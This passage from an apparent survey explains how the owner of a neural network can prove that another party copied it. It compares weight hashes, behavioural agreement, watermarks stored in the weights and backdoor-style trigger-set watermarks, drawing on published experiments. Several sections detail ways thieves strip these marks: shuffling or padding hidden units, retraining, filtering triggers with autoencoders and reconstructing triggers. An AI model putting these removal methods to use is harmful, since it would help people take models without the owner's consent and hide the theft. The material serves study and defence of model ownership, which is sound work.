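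Paths of low loss also connect networks that started from different random weights. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which the straight line between two such networks passed through weights with high loss, but a curved path of low loss connected every pair examined. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) discusses the stronger hypothesis that reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's allows the path to be straight.

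### How much fine-tuning changes the weights

A fine-tuned model can stay very close to the original model and still differ from it in almost every stored number. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of methods for merging fine-tuned models, treats a model's weights as a point in space. The original model was 1,427.2 units from zero, and fine-tuning moved it by 6.34 units, less than half a percent of that distance. Yet in the layers the study examined, only 2 to 7% of the weights kept exactly the same bits. The embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, were an exception, with 81% unchanged.

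Repeating the fine-tuning three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, produced models whose weights were 6.6 to 6.8 units from those of the first fine-tuned version. This was slightly further than the first version had moved from the original model.

How many weights change depends heavily on the type of fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published language models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answers that earn a reward more likely, left 68.5 to 96% unchanged.

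These shares may overstate how many weights are identical for hashing, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises such fixed tolerances and uses a comparison that accounts for the uneven gaps between bfloat16 values. One long reinforcement-learning run in that study left only 36.3% of the weights unchanged. Even if 96% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model stayed the same, 280 million would have changed, and changing just one changes the hash.

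Fine-tuning leaves some weights unchanged only because of rounding. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart, so a training step that would add 0.0001 to a weight does not change the stored number. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examined 40 robot-control models fine-tuned in bfloat16 with a step size of 0.0001. In six weight matrices of each model, a median of 22% of the weights matched the original bit for bit, compared with 0.1% for a model trained from scratch.

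In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a language model twice on the same data. The first run could update every weight, and the second could update only those that the first had changed. The two models differed in 6% of their weights, and their average scores on five tests were 40.3 and 41.9.

Longer training moves a model's weights further from its parent's. Tondi and colleagues expect retraining a network for a new task to change it more than further training on the old one. *REEF* (2024) compared descendants of the language model Llama 2 with the original, using a similarity score calculated from the weights. The score was 0.50 for a descendant with 13 billion tokens of further training and 0.26 for one with 500 billion. Zhu and colleagues mention a descendant, Llemma, whose further training used 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

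### Training the same model again

Training from scratch with a new seed produces entirely different weights. Fort and colleagues trained several networks on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, each from its own random starting point, and compared the resulting weights by their cosine similarity:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁·θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their weights were nearly at right angles.

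van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied the effect of the seed in language models. They analysed 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 fell clearly outside the normal range on any of the tests used to compare them.

Even fixing the seed does not guarantee the same file, because computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, since the format has no value for 257, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258. Higher precision reduces the error but does not remove it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different processors split long sums in different ways, so the same training program can produce different bits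 on different hardware.

Training can greatly amplify such differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that rounding alone can make two runs with identical settings produce meaningfully different models. Developers can prevent this with considerable effort, and the same paper credits DeepSeek-V4 with a training system that gives identical bits on every run. Without such a system, a developer who honestly repeats its own training run will get a model whose hash does not match the first.

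### When retraining costs accuracy

Retraining doesn't always preserve accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on two versions of a language model with 14 billion weights after full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, one version lost 10.8 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 23.6.

Training from scratch can go wrong as well. The two outliers in van der Wal and colleagues' study were both models with 410 million weights whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. Smaller models instead lost accuracy between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 of 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues link this drop to earlier work on a mismatch between the small size of such models' internal representations and the demands of predicting words.

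A model retrained for a new task can lose its old abilities altogether. Adi and colleagues gave their ImageNet classifier a new output layer and retrained it to sort CIFAR-10 pictures, which it did with 90.53% accuracy. The new layer chooses among ten categories, so the classifier could no longer choose among ImageNet's thousand. Someone who copied the model may not mind, since starting from the copied weights still made the new classifier cheaper to train.

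### Why a hash cannot measure closeness

A hash detects all these changes but does not show how large they are. In standard text encoding, the letters b and c are 01100010 and 01100011, which differ only in the last bit. Their SHA-256 digests, which begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03, differ in 120 of 256 bits. Two unrelated files would typically give a similar result, since their digests differ in 128 bits on average.

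Some hashes tolerate small changes. One simple design fixes 256 random directions in advance and uses one bit for each to record whether the list of weights points towards it or away from it. Two lists of weights at an angle of φ degrees have hashes that differ in about 256 × φ/180 bits. This would work well for the fine-tuned model in *Altair-Nidhogg*. Its weights started 1,427.2 units from the origin and moved by 6.34 units, which turned them by at most about 0.25 degrees, so on average less than one bit of the hash would change.

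But reordering and rescaling the hidden units defeats a tolerant hash. In the two-unit network, the original weights (1, −1, 2, 3) and the rewritten weights (−1, 4, 3, 0.5) compute the same function, but their cosine similarity is 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. Their tolerant hashes would differ in about 118 bits, compared with about 128 for unrelated weights at right angles. If Birch shuffled the hidden units of the model it had copied from Alder, the tolerant hash would be of almost no use to Alder.

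*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats these two symmetries as the key problem in comparing networks by their weights. An owner could try to remove them by converting every model to a standard form before hashing it. In a ReLU network, for example, this could mean rescaling each unit so that its input weights have length 1, then sorting the units by some property of their weights. This would work for exact copies. But after fine-tuning, two units with nearly equal values might swap places in the sorted list, and a unit that moved further would shift all the units in between. Tests that match the hidden units of two models can still work after such changes, but they need the full weights of both models, which a digest does not contain.

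### Equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not which inputs it gets right. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 700 of 10,000 pictures, an error rate of 7%. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every picture. If they never mislabel the same picture, they disagree on 1,400, or 14%. In general, two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on up to a share e₁ + e₂ of inputs, as long as that sum does not exceed 100%.

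Two equally accurate models can disagree on more inputs when their accuracy is lower. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned twice with different seeds. Both versions are right on 60% of the inputs, but their predictions match on only 20%, the lowest share possible at that accuracy.

Quantised models show the same effect. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing a language model makes some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right. These changes, which they call flips, largely cancel out, so accuracy barely moves. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a particular test. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they answered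 different questions correctly. Across all the comparisons, the median share of questions that only one model got right was 12%.

Singh also compared two 4-bit versions of the same model on GSM8K. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.5% went from wrong to right.

For language models, it is possible to estimate the number of changed choices from the models' probabilities. If the original assigns probability p(v) to each possible next token v and the copy assigns q(v), the total variation between them is

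TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the copy gives them 44%, 46% and 10%. The total variation is 0.06, and the most probable token has changed from the first to the second. If the first token had started at 80%, a shift of the same size would not have changed which token was most probable. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. With weights at 2 bits, the most probable token changed at 94 to 100% of positions.

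Independently trained models also disagree, which makes behaviour usable as evidence of copying. Fort and colleagues found that networks saved at different stages of one training run made similar predictions, even when their weights had moved far apart. Networks trained from different random starting points made much less similar predictions. When van der Wal and colleagues trained language models with different random seeds, agreement between the models settled at a κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two models would match on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they match on 62.5%.

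Alder therefore needs questions that modified copies of its model usually answer the same way as the original, but that independently trained models usually answer differently. The questions must distinguish the two groups even when quantisation or fine-tuning has changed some of a copy's answers.

As models grow, it may become harder to tell a copy from an independent model by asking ordinary questions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. If this continues at larger sizes, unrelated models trained on similar data could become more alike.

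## Watermarks stored in the weights

An owner can put a deliberate mark into a model during training instead of relying on differences that arise by chance. The earliest watermarks for neural networks store a string of bits in the weights. To check a suspect model for the string, the owner has to read its weights, as they would to compute a hash. Unlike a hash, the string they recover stays the same after small changes to the weights.

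### Writing and reading the bits

Uchida and colleagues proposed the first of these watermarks in 2017, and Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it in full. The owner chooses one layer of an image classifier and a secret message b of T bits. Such a layer contains many filters, small blocks of weights that each detect one pattern in a picture. The owner averages the filters, which gives a single list w of M numbers, and generates a secret matrix X of random numbers with T rows and M columns. Each row of X produces one bit:

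bit j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji·w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

In an unmarked model these bits are random, so about half of them match b by chance. To make them all match, the owner adds a term E_R to the ordinary training loss E₀:

E = E₀ + λ·E_R

E_R = −Σ_j [b_j·log y_j + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji·w_i)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. E_R shrinks as each y_j approaches the matching bit of b. λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, sets how much weight training gives the mark relative to the model's main task. Training changes w but not X.

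Suppose that w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the rows of X are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first row gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which counts as 1, and the second gives −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5, which counts as 0. If the message is 1, 0, both bits are already right, but minimizing E_R still moves the two sums further from zero. One training step of size 0.1 on E_R alone changes them to about 0.16 and −0.53.

This distance from zero protects the mark. If somebody fine-tunes the original weights to (0.25, −0.12, 0.37), the sums become 0.13 and −0.49, and the bits are still 1, 0. Fine-tuning that shifts w by δ changes the j-th sum by X_j·δ, where X_j is the j-th row of X. The bit flips only if this change pushes the sum toward zero and is larger than the sum's distance from zero. Nagai and colleagues draw the entries of X from a standard normal distribution, so somebody who fine-tunes the model without knowing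 X will typically change each sum by about the length of δ.

The mark had almost no effect on accuracy. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a 256-bit mark mislabelled 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. When Nagai and colleagues wrote the bits into a trained model without further training on its task, the error rate rose to 10.57%. They also tried simpler matrices that tied each bit to one entry of w or to the difference between two entries. These visibly distorted the distribution of the layer's weights, while the random matrix spread the mark across the weights without a noticeable change. The mark should have fewer bits than w has entries, because a longer one would impose more conditions than there are entries to adjust.

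### Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

Nagai and colleagues fine-tuned two marked classifiers, one on its original training images and the other on CIFAR-10, an image collection it had not been trained on. All 256 bits of the mark remained correct in both. They then pruned the marked layer by setting its smallest weights to zero. The mark had no errors with 65% of the weights pruned and only two wrong bits with 80% pruned.

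Overwriting did more damage. Nagai and colleagues trained a second mark into the same layer with a different secret matrix, as a thief who knew the method might. In a layer where w had 576 entries, a new 256-bit mark made 31% of the original bits wrong, and a 1,024-bit mark left the original bits no better than random. Where w had 2,304 entries, new marks of the same lengths made only 0.4% and 20% of the original bits wrong.

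Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) responded with *DeepSigns*, which moves the mark from the weights to the activations they produce. The owner picks one or more classes, such as "cat", and averages a hidden layer's activations over training pictures of each class. A secret matrix turns these averages into bits, much as X does in Uchida's method, and extra loss terms make the bits match the message. The owner still needs access to the suspect model's internals, because an ordinary interface does not reveal hidden activations.

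The hidden-layer marks in DeepSigns had no bit errors after 200 more rounds of training or after overwriting. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues compare this with error rates of 31 to 53% for Uchida's mark after overwriting, but those rates match the figures from Nagai and colleagues' experiment, so the two methods did not face the same attack. Two of the three DeepSigns test networks also carried only 4 bits per marked class, which an unrelated model would match by chance one time in 16.

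Tondi and colleagues were less confident about retraining, judging that most existing watermarks offered very limited protection against it, especially when somebody retrains the network for a different task. Their own method chooses the marked weights before training, makes them unusually large without letting their distribution stand out, and freezes them while the rest of the network learns. A thief can still change these weights later, but has to change them more to flip a bit of the watermark.

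### NeuralMark

A newer method, NeuralMark, tries to prevent overwriting by hiding which weights carry the mark. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, start from a secret matrix K and hash it. The digest serves as the message b. It also selects the weights:

1. The owner writes out the layer's weights in a row and repeats the digest alongside them.
2. The owner keeps the weights that stand next to a 1 and discards the others.
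3. The owner repeats this selection on the remaining weights, normally for four rounds in all, which leaves roughly one weight in sixteen.
4. The owner averages neighbouring weights among those left and trains b into the averages by Uchida's method, with K in place of X.

An attacker who overwrites the mark with a different key will mostly select different weights. In Yao and colleagues' example, the layer has 16 weights, the owner's digest is 1010 and the attacker's is 0110. After one round, the owner and attacker each have eight weights and share four. After two rounds, they each have four and share none.

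A checker verifies the mark by confirming that b is the hash of K and that at least 226 of the 256 bits (88.28%) match. If each bit had a one-half probability of matching, that many would match by chance about once in 10³⁸ attempts. The hash makes it much harder to invent a key that fits somebody else's finished model, which is easy with Uchida's method.

Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same image classifiers. After they fine-tuned all the weights on a new set of pictures, NeuralMark kept every bit and Uchida's mark kept 92 to 100%. They then overwrote each mark with a new one whose loss term counted 1,000 times as much as the original's. In one of these tests, NeuralMark again kept every bit, while Uchida's mark fell to 53.9%, close to chance.

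Larger training steps damaged NeuralMark more. At a learning rate of 0.01, one classifier kept 92% of its bits and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. At 0.1, the mark fell below the threshold, but a classifier that otherwise scored around 72% on its new task scored only 52%, so a thief would gain little from it.

The method also embedded a watermark in two small language models from the GPT-2 family. Every bit was readable after training, and the quality of the text hardly changed. The attack experiments used image classifiers, so they are weaker evidence for language models.

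### Reordering the hidden units

All these marks depend on the position of each number. In the small example, swapping the last two entries of w gives (0.2, 0.4, −0.1). The sums become 0.6 and 0.5, so the bits are 1, 1 instead of 1, 0. A thief can reorder a network's hidden units in this way without changing any of its answers.

Uchida and colleagues had partly foreseen this. They average over all the filters in a layer, so the order of those filters does not affect w. But each filter also has a separate slice of weights for every filter in the previous layer, so reordering the previous layer's filters rearranges these slices and therefore the entries of w.

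Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, shuffled the units in the marked layers of two image classifiers. The rate of successful verification fell to 0.0% for all four watermarking methods they tested, including Uchida's.

Thieves can also add units without changing the model's output. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to do this. Two new units with identical input weights and output weights of 5 and −5 always cancel out. An existing unit with an output weight of 2 can become two copies with output weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The thief then shuffles and rescales the units to make the additions hard to spot.

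Yan and colleagues tried this attack on nine published methods, including Uchida's and DeepSigns. DeepSigns was vulnerable because its list of average activations also has a fixed order and length. Most of the verification programs could not run because the layers no longer had the expected size. Even after they trimmed the layers back to size, the bits were still mostly unreadable. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% extra units was enough to defeat the mark. The attack needed no training data or knowledge of the watermark, and it did not change accuracy. The classifier with Uchida's mark, for example, stayed at 91.55%.

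NeuralMark selects weights by position, so reordering them should scramble its watermark too. Yao and colleagues list forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning as attacks, but not reordering.

### Putting the units back in order

Reordering the units does not erase the bits, so an owner who restores the original order can read the mark again. Li and colleagues restore the order using secret inputs prepared in advance. Each input makes every unit in the marked layer produce an output near either 0 or 2.5, so 160 inputs give each unit a 160-bit code that identifies it after reordering. The codes differ enough that a unit can still be recognised when up to about 40% of its bits flip.

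On one of the classifiers, realigning the units raised successful verification of Uchida's mark from zero to about 95%. The figure was 90% if the attacker had also fine-tuned the model, and 74% if the attacker had pruned units.

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) match each unit in the original model to the unit in the suspect model whose input weights have the highest cosine similarity. In one layer of an image classifier, this put every unit back in its original position after further training equal to 2% of the original training. Sorting the units by the size of their weights does not require the original model, but it worked badly because quantisation changed the order before it reduced accuracy.

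If an attacker has added units, the owner has to remove them before matching the rest. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, feed test inputs to the suspect model and look for units that are active on the same inputs with proportional outputs. They merge each group into one unit by combining the output weights, or delete the group if those weights cancel out. They tested this on four types of image classifier after adding 20% extra units and shuffling and rescaling the result. Once they had matched the repaired weights to a clean copy of the model, they could read all nine watermarks they tested as well as before the attack. The repair usually took less than a minute.

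Jiang and colleagues' method apparently needs the original model to read most of the marks, though they present it as working without one. It may not need the original to remove the extra units. In their fallback scores, which do not rely on a match with the clean copy, 43 to 60% of the bits in Uchida's mark were correct, about what guessing would give. Only RIGA, which reads the bits with a small trained network instead of a fixed matrix, recovered well, at 90 to 99%.

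An owner will normally have kept the original, so needing it is not a serious obstacle, but it does make the watermark less valuable. If Alder can pair most of the hidden units in Birch's model with units in its own, the pairing is already strong evidence that Birch copied the weights. The watermark then mainly adds its message, which could identify the customer who received that copy.

Another approach is to design a mark that does not depend on the order of the units. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores the mark in certain frequency components of each filter, which describe how the weights vary across the filter's grid. These components stay stable during training, and reordering or rescaling the filters changes them only in a predictable way. In classifiers trained on four image datasets, the detection rate was 100% after the filters were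 randomly reordered.

### Suspects whose weights carry no readable mark

Even a watermark that survives every change to the weights is useless until the owner can read them. Li and colleagues suggest that an owner might get access in competitions, engineering tests or lawsuits. Yan and colleagues describe a two-stage dispute in which the owner first gathers evidence by querying the suspect model, then obtains its weights through law enforcement. A weight watermark could help Alder only at the second stage, so Alder would need other evidence to get a court order for Birch's file.

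A model trained by distillation does not inherit the mark. Nagai and colleagues trained a new network on the answers of a marked one, using the same architecture and pictures but new random weights. The student's error rate was 8.40%, compared with 8.05% for its teacher, and 54% of the watermark bits read from the student were wrong. If Birch had trained a student on the answers of Alder's model, Alder would find no mark even if it had the student's complete file.

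## Watermarks made of secret inputs and chosen wrong answers

Adi and colleagues designed their 2018 watermark for owners who have only black-box access to a suspect model. The owner trains an image classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a small set of secret pictures, called the trigger set. One trigger was an abstract image that the classifier learned to label "automobile". To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the same pictures. If the model returns nearly all the chosen labels, it is probably the owner's model or a modified copy, because an unrelated classifier is unlikely to give those answers.

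Attackers use the same technique to hide backdoors in models. It works because an over-parameterised network can memorise a few odd examples and stay accurate on ordinary ones.

### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

Adi and colleagues describe the watermark as three algorithms:

1. KeyGen picks the trigger pictures and a wrong label for each, then computes a commitment to every picture and label. The pictures, the labels and the random numbers that open the commitments form the secret marking key. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes.
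2. Mark trains the model to give the chosen labels on the trigger set while staying accurate on all other inputs.
3. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model. It checks that every chosen label really is wrong, that the pictures and labels match the published commitments, and that the model returns the chosen label for all but a small share ε of the triggers.

Without the check for wrong labels, somebody could falsely claim any accurate classifier by committing to ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The commitments stop people from inventing a trigger set to fit a model they have already seen, provided everyone can tell when the commitments were published. Whoever runs Verify learns the secret triggers, so this version needs an honest checker, such as a court.

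The watermark should have four properties. It should preserve the model's function, so a marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one. It should be unremovable, so nobody can use little computation to turn the marked model into an accurate model without the mark, even if they know the algorithm and have the published commitments. It should be unforgeable, so somebody who has only those commitments cannot convince a third party that the model is theirs. And it should rule out trivial ownership, which means nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits models they have never seen.

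### What the security theorem assumes

Adi and colleagues prove that the watermark has all four properties if secure commitments and a "strong" backdoor exist. The commitments hide the triggers, so the published key does not help a thief remove the watermark. They also cannot be changed later, so a forger has to guess a model's answers before seeing the model. But the claim that nobody can remove the watermark depends on the assumption that the backdoor is strong.

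A strong backdoor has to be hard to remove for anyone who does not know the triggers. A thief with enough data and computing power can always train a clean model from scratch, so the definition requires only that starting from the marked model saves the thief no work. If a procedure can turn the marked model into an accurate, unmarked one in a certain time, it must also be able to turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in the same time.

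Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a real neural network meets this condition. Experiments can support the assumption by showing that particular attacks fail, but they cannot rule out untried attacks. A single successful attack that needs few resources refutes the assumption for a given design.

### Marking and fine-tuning real classifiers

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class. They watermarked some classifiers during initial training, adding two of these triggers to every batch of 100 training pictures. They trained others normally and then added the triggers in a further round of training. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of 10.

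| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Triggers given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, marked afterwards | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, marked afterwards | 73.62% | 100% |

The mark had no clear effect on accuracy, which rose slightly on one collection and fell slightly on the other. On ImageNet, a marked classifier was 0.13 percentage points less accurate than an unmarked one.

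Adi and colleagues then tried to remove the marks with four kinds of fine-tuning:

- They trained only the last layer further.
- They trained all the layers further.
- They replaced the last layer with random weights and trained only that layer.
- They replaced the last layer with random weights and trained all the layers.

The tests assumed that the thief had as many training images as the owner and trained on them for as many passes. Marks trained in from scratch survived at least as well as marks added afterwards in every test. The difference was largest on CIFAR-100 under the fourth and harshest treatment, where the mark added afterwards lost many of its triggers. An owner should therefore plan the watermark before training begins, since retraining a finished model to include one is expensive.

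These tests were mild in one respect, because Adi and colleagues fine-tuned with the last and smallest step size of the original training, about a hundredth of the initial one. Larger steps remove more of a watermark but also reduce accuracy more.

Adi and colleagues also considered a rival who trains a second trigger set into a stolen model to claim it. They added 100 new triggers to a classifier that had been trained from scratch with the original ones, then fine-tuned all its layers, with and without replacing the last one. The classifier still gave the chosen wrong answers for the original triggers, but no longer did so for many of the new ones. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a rival can only add a mark after the model has been trained.

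The mark also partly survived when they retrained the classifiers on a different image dataset, STL-10. The CIFAR-10 model still gave 72% of the chosen labels, and the CIFAR-100 model gave 62%. But to measure this, they had to put the original last layer back, which an owner with only black-box access cannot do. A thief who changes the task can therefore defeat the check even when most of the mark is still in the weights.

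### The chance of a false match

Suppose an owner sends 20 triggers to a classifier with 10 classes and accuses its operator if at least 18 answers match. If an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability 1/10, independently of the others, the chance of a false accusation is

P = Σ C(20, k) · (1/10)ᵏ · (9/10)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 18, 19, 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 triggers. Exactly 18 matches contribute 190 × 0.81 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 1.539 × 10⁻¹⁶. Exactly 19 contribute 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, and all 20 contribute 10⁻²⁰. The total is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

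At that rate, even a search through 2.9 million unrelated models would almost certainly produce no false accusations. With a lower threshold of 10 matches out of 20, the chance would be about 7 in a million for each model, and the same search would produce about 21 false accusations.

The calculation depends on how the owner chose the labels. If the owner drew each label at random, with equal chances for all ten classes and independently of the other labels, an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability 1/10 whatever it answers. It could call every abstract picture "bird" and the calculation would still hold. Three things can break it:

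- The owner gives all the triggers the same label. A model that happens to put all such pictures in that class would then match every one.
- The suspect's developer has seen the triggers and labels, for example because they leaked into a public dataset.
- The owner picks the 20 triggers after seeing the answers. An unmarked model matches about 10 of 100 triggers by luck, and an owner who reported only those could claim a perfect score.

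This calculation also doesn't cover a forger who chooses the labels instead of drawing them at random. To cover that case, Adi and colleagues assume that a model's answers to pictures with no right label are random. This is a stronger assumption, because models trained on similar data may well label strange pictures in similar ways.

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured how often unmarked models match the trigger labels. For each of several designs, they generated 100 trigger sets of 100 pictures and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers. For random labels on abstract pictures, they estimated that an unmarked model would match more than 15.0% of the labels one time in 20. Treating the matches as independent gives nearly the same figure, 14.9%. For a design that adds noise to ordinary pictures and gives them all one label, the corresponding threshold was 48.7%, so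 an owner using that design would need many more matches before accusing anyone.

Adi and colleagues also include a formula for the smallest safe trigger set, but it appears to have a sign error. For ten classes and an allowed error ε of 10%, it gives a negative number of pictures. The binomial sum above does not have this problem and is exact under the same assumptions.

### How thieves remove the triggers

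A thief who has the weights can try to remove the watermark by retraining the model on ordinary pictures, sometimes after pruning it. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) tested this attack on several earlier designs. One used pictures of the handwritten digit 1 as triggers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and labelled them all "airplane". Retraining on new pictures, without pruning, cut the share of triggers that the model labelled "airplane" from 100% to 1%, while accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.4%. The thief had a tenth as many pictures as the full training collection.

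A thief can also change the owner's pictures as they arrive, without changing the model. Namba and Sakuma trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Since it had learned only what ordinary pictures look like, its reconstructions tended to lose added logos and noise. The thief's service reconstructs each incoming picture. If the picture or the model's answer changes unusually much, the service treats the picture as a trigger and answers from the reconstruction. It answers most other customers' pictures from the originals, so accuracy falls only a little.

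On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 98% of triggers that carried a grey "test" logo, and reconstruction reduced their matches from 100% to 7%. It caught only 27% of the handwritten-digit triggers, and those still matched after reconstruction, but simple retraining had already removed the watermark that used them. None of the designs resisted both kinds of attack on all four image datasets.

In the broadest comparison, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks against a large set of attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the matches fell below the threshold measured for unmarked models and accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. Every watermark failed against at least one attack. No single attack from earlier work removed all the watermarks, but combinations of attacks did. On CIFAR-10, thieves could remove any of the watermarks while losing less than one percentage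 point of accuracy.

Adi and colleagues' watermark was among the quickest to remove on CIFAR-10. The fastest successful attack took a negligible amount of time, compared with about an hour to train a new classifier. Blurring the input images also defeated the watermark on CIFAR-10, though not on ImageNet. The security theorem assumes a strong backdoor, which by definition cannot be removed this quickly. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the design that Adi and colleagues tested.

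Some of the attacks need a lot of data. A thief needed at least 500,000 pictures to train a replacement on the answers of an ImageNet classifier. Changing the stolen weights directly usually takes fewer resources, and Lukas and colleagues gave attackers who did this up to a third of the training data.

A third approach is to reconstruct the trigger. The thief searches for a small pattern that pushes many ordinary pictures into one class. Any pattern that does this unusually well may resemble the secret one. The thief then adds it to ordinary pictures, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model until the pattern has no effect. The reconstructed pattern does not have to match the owner's trigger exactly, because networks usually respond to similar patterns in similar ways.

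### Marks designed to resist removal

Namba and Sakuma made two changes in response to the attacks they had found. They used unaltered training pictures as triggers and changed only the labels, for example by labelling one particular photograph of a dog "cat". A thief sees the pictures without their labels, so he cannot tell a trigger from an ordinary request. A model trained independently will give the chosen label only if it makes that specific mistake.

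Retraining or pruning easily erases a few memorised exceptions like these, so Namba and Sakuma also changed how the network uses its weights. Before each calculation, they replace every weight θᵢ in a layer by

θᵢ · exp(|θᵢ|·T) / maxⱼ exp(|θⱼ|·T)

With T = 2, the value used in the experiments, weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 in a layer act like weights of about 0.017, 0.18 and 1.0. Small weights hardly affect the answer, so training has to store the triggers in the large ones. Pruning leaves large weights in place, and retraining is less likely to undo them.

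With 20 triggers, the check separated marked from unmarked models perfectly on all four picture collections, whether the model was pruned or the pictures were altered. With five triggers, its worst score was about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging pruning lowered the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 82.5%.

According to Lukas and colleagues, Jia and colleagues instead entangled the mark with the main task by making triggers and ordinary pictures share the same hidden units. The owner picks two classes that the model already treats as similar, adds a secret pattern to pictures from one and labels them as the other. An extra loss term then makes the hidden activations for triggers and ordinary pictures hard to tell apart. Removing this watermark lowered the stolen model's accuracy on ImageNet by about three percentage points, the largest drop among the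 eleven watermarks in the comparison.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, built their triggers entirely from ordinary training pictures. For example, they blended a car with a cat and labelled the result as a third class. They also switched off random weights during training so that the watermark would not depend on just a few of them. A detector they trained to recognise the blended triggers caught 77% of them but also flagged 44% of ordinary pictures, so a thief who altered everything it flagged would spoil the service for honest customers.

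In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend against thieves who reconstruct the trigger. Their trigger is a 6-by-6 patch of random pixels, and the model assigns any picture containing it to one chosen class. They also train the model on correctly labelled pictures containing noisy versions of the patch, so that it learns to respond only to a very close match. If a thief then finds a roughly similar patch and trains the model to ignore it, this does little to weaken the real trigger.

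The table compares these designs on CIFAR-10. The figures for fine-tuning and pruning come from Wen and colleagues. The other three columns come from Qiu and colleagues, who used a different network and three attacks that reconstruct triggers (Dehydra, MOTH and FeatureRE). Each figure is the percentage of triggers that still received the chosen label.

| Watermark | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
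|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 84 | 75 | 15 | 76 | 97 |
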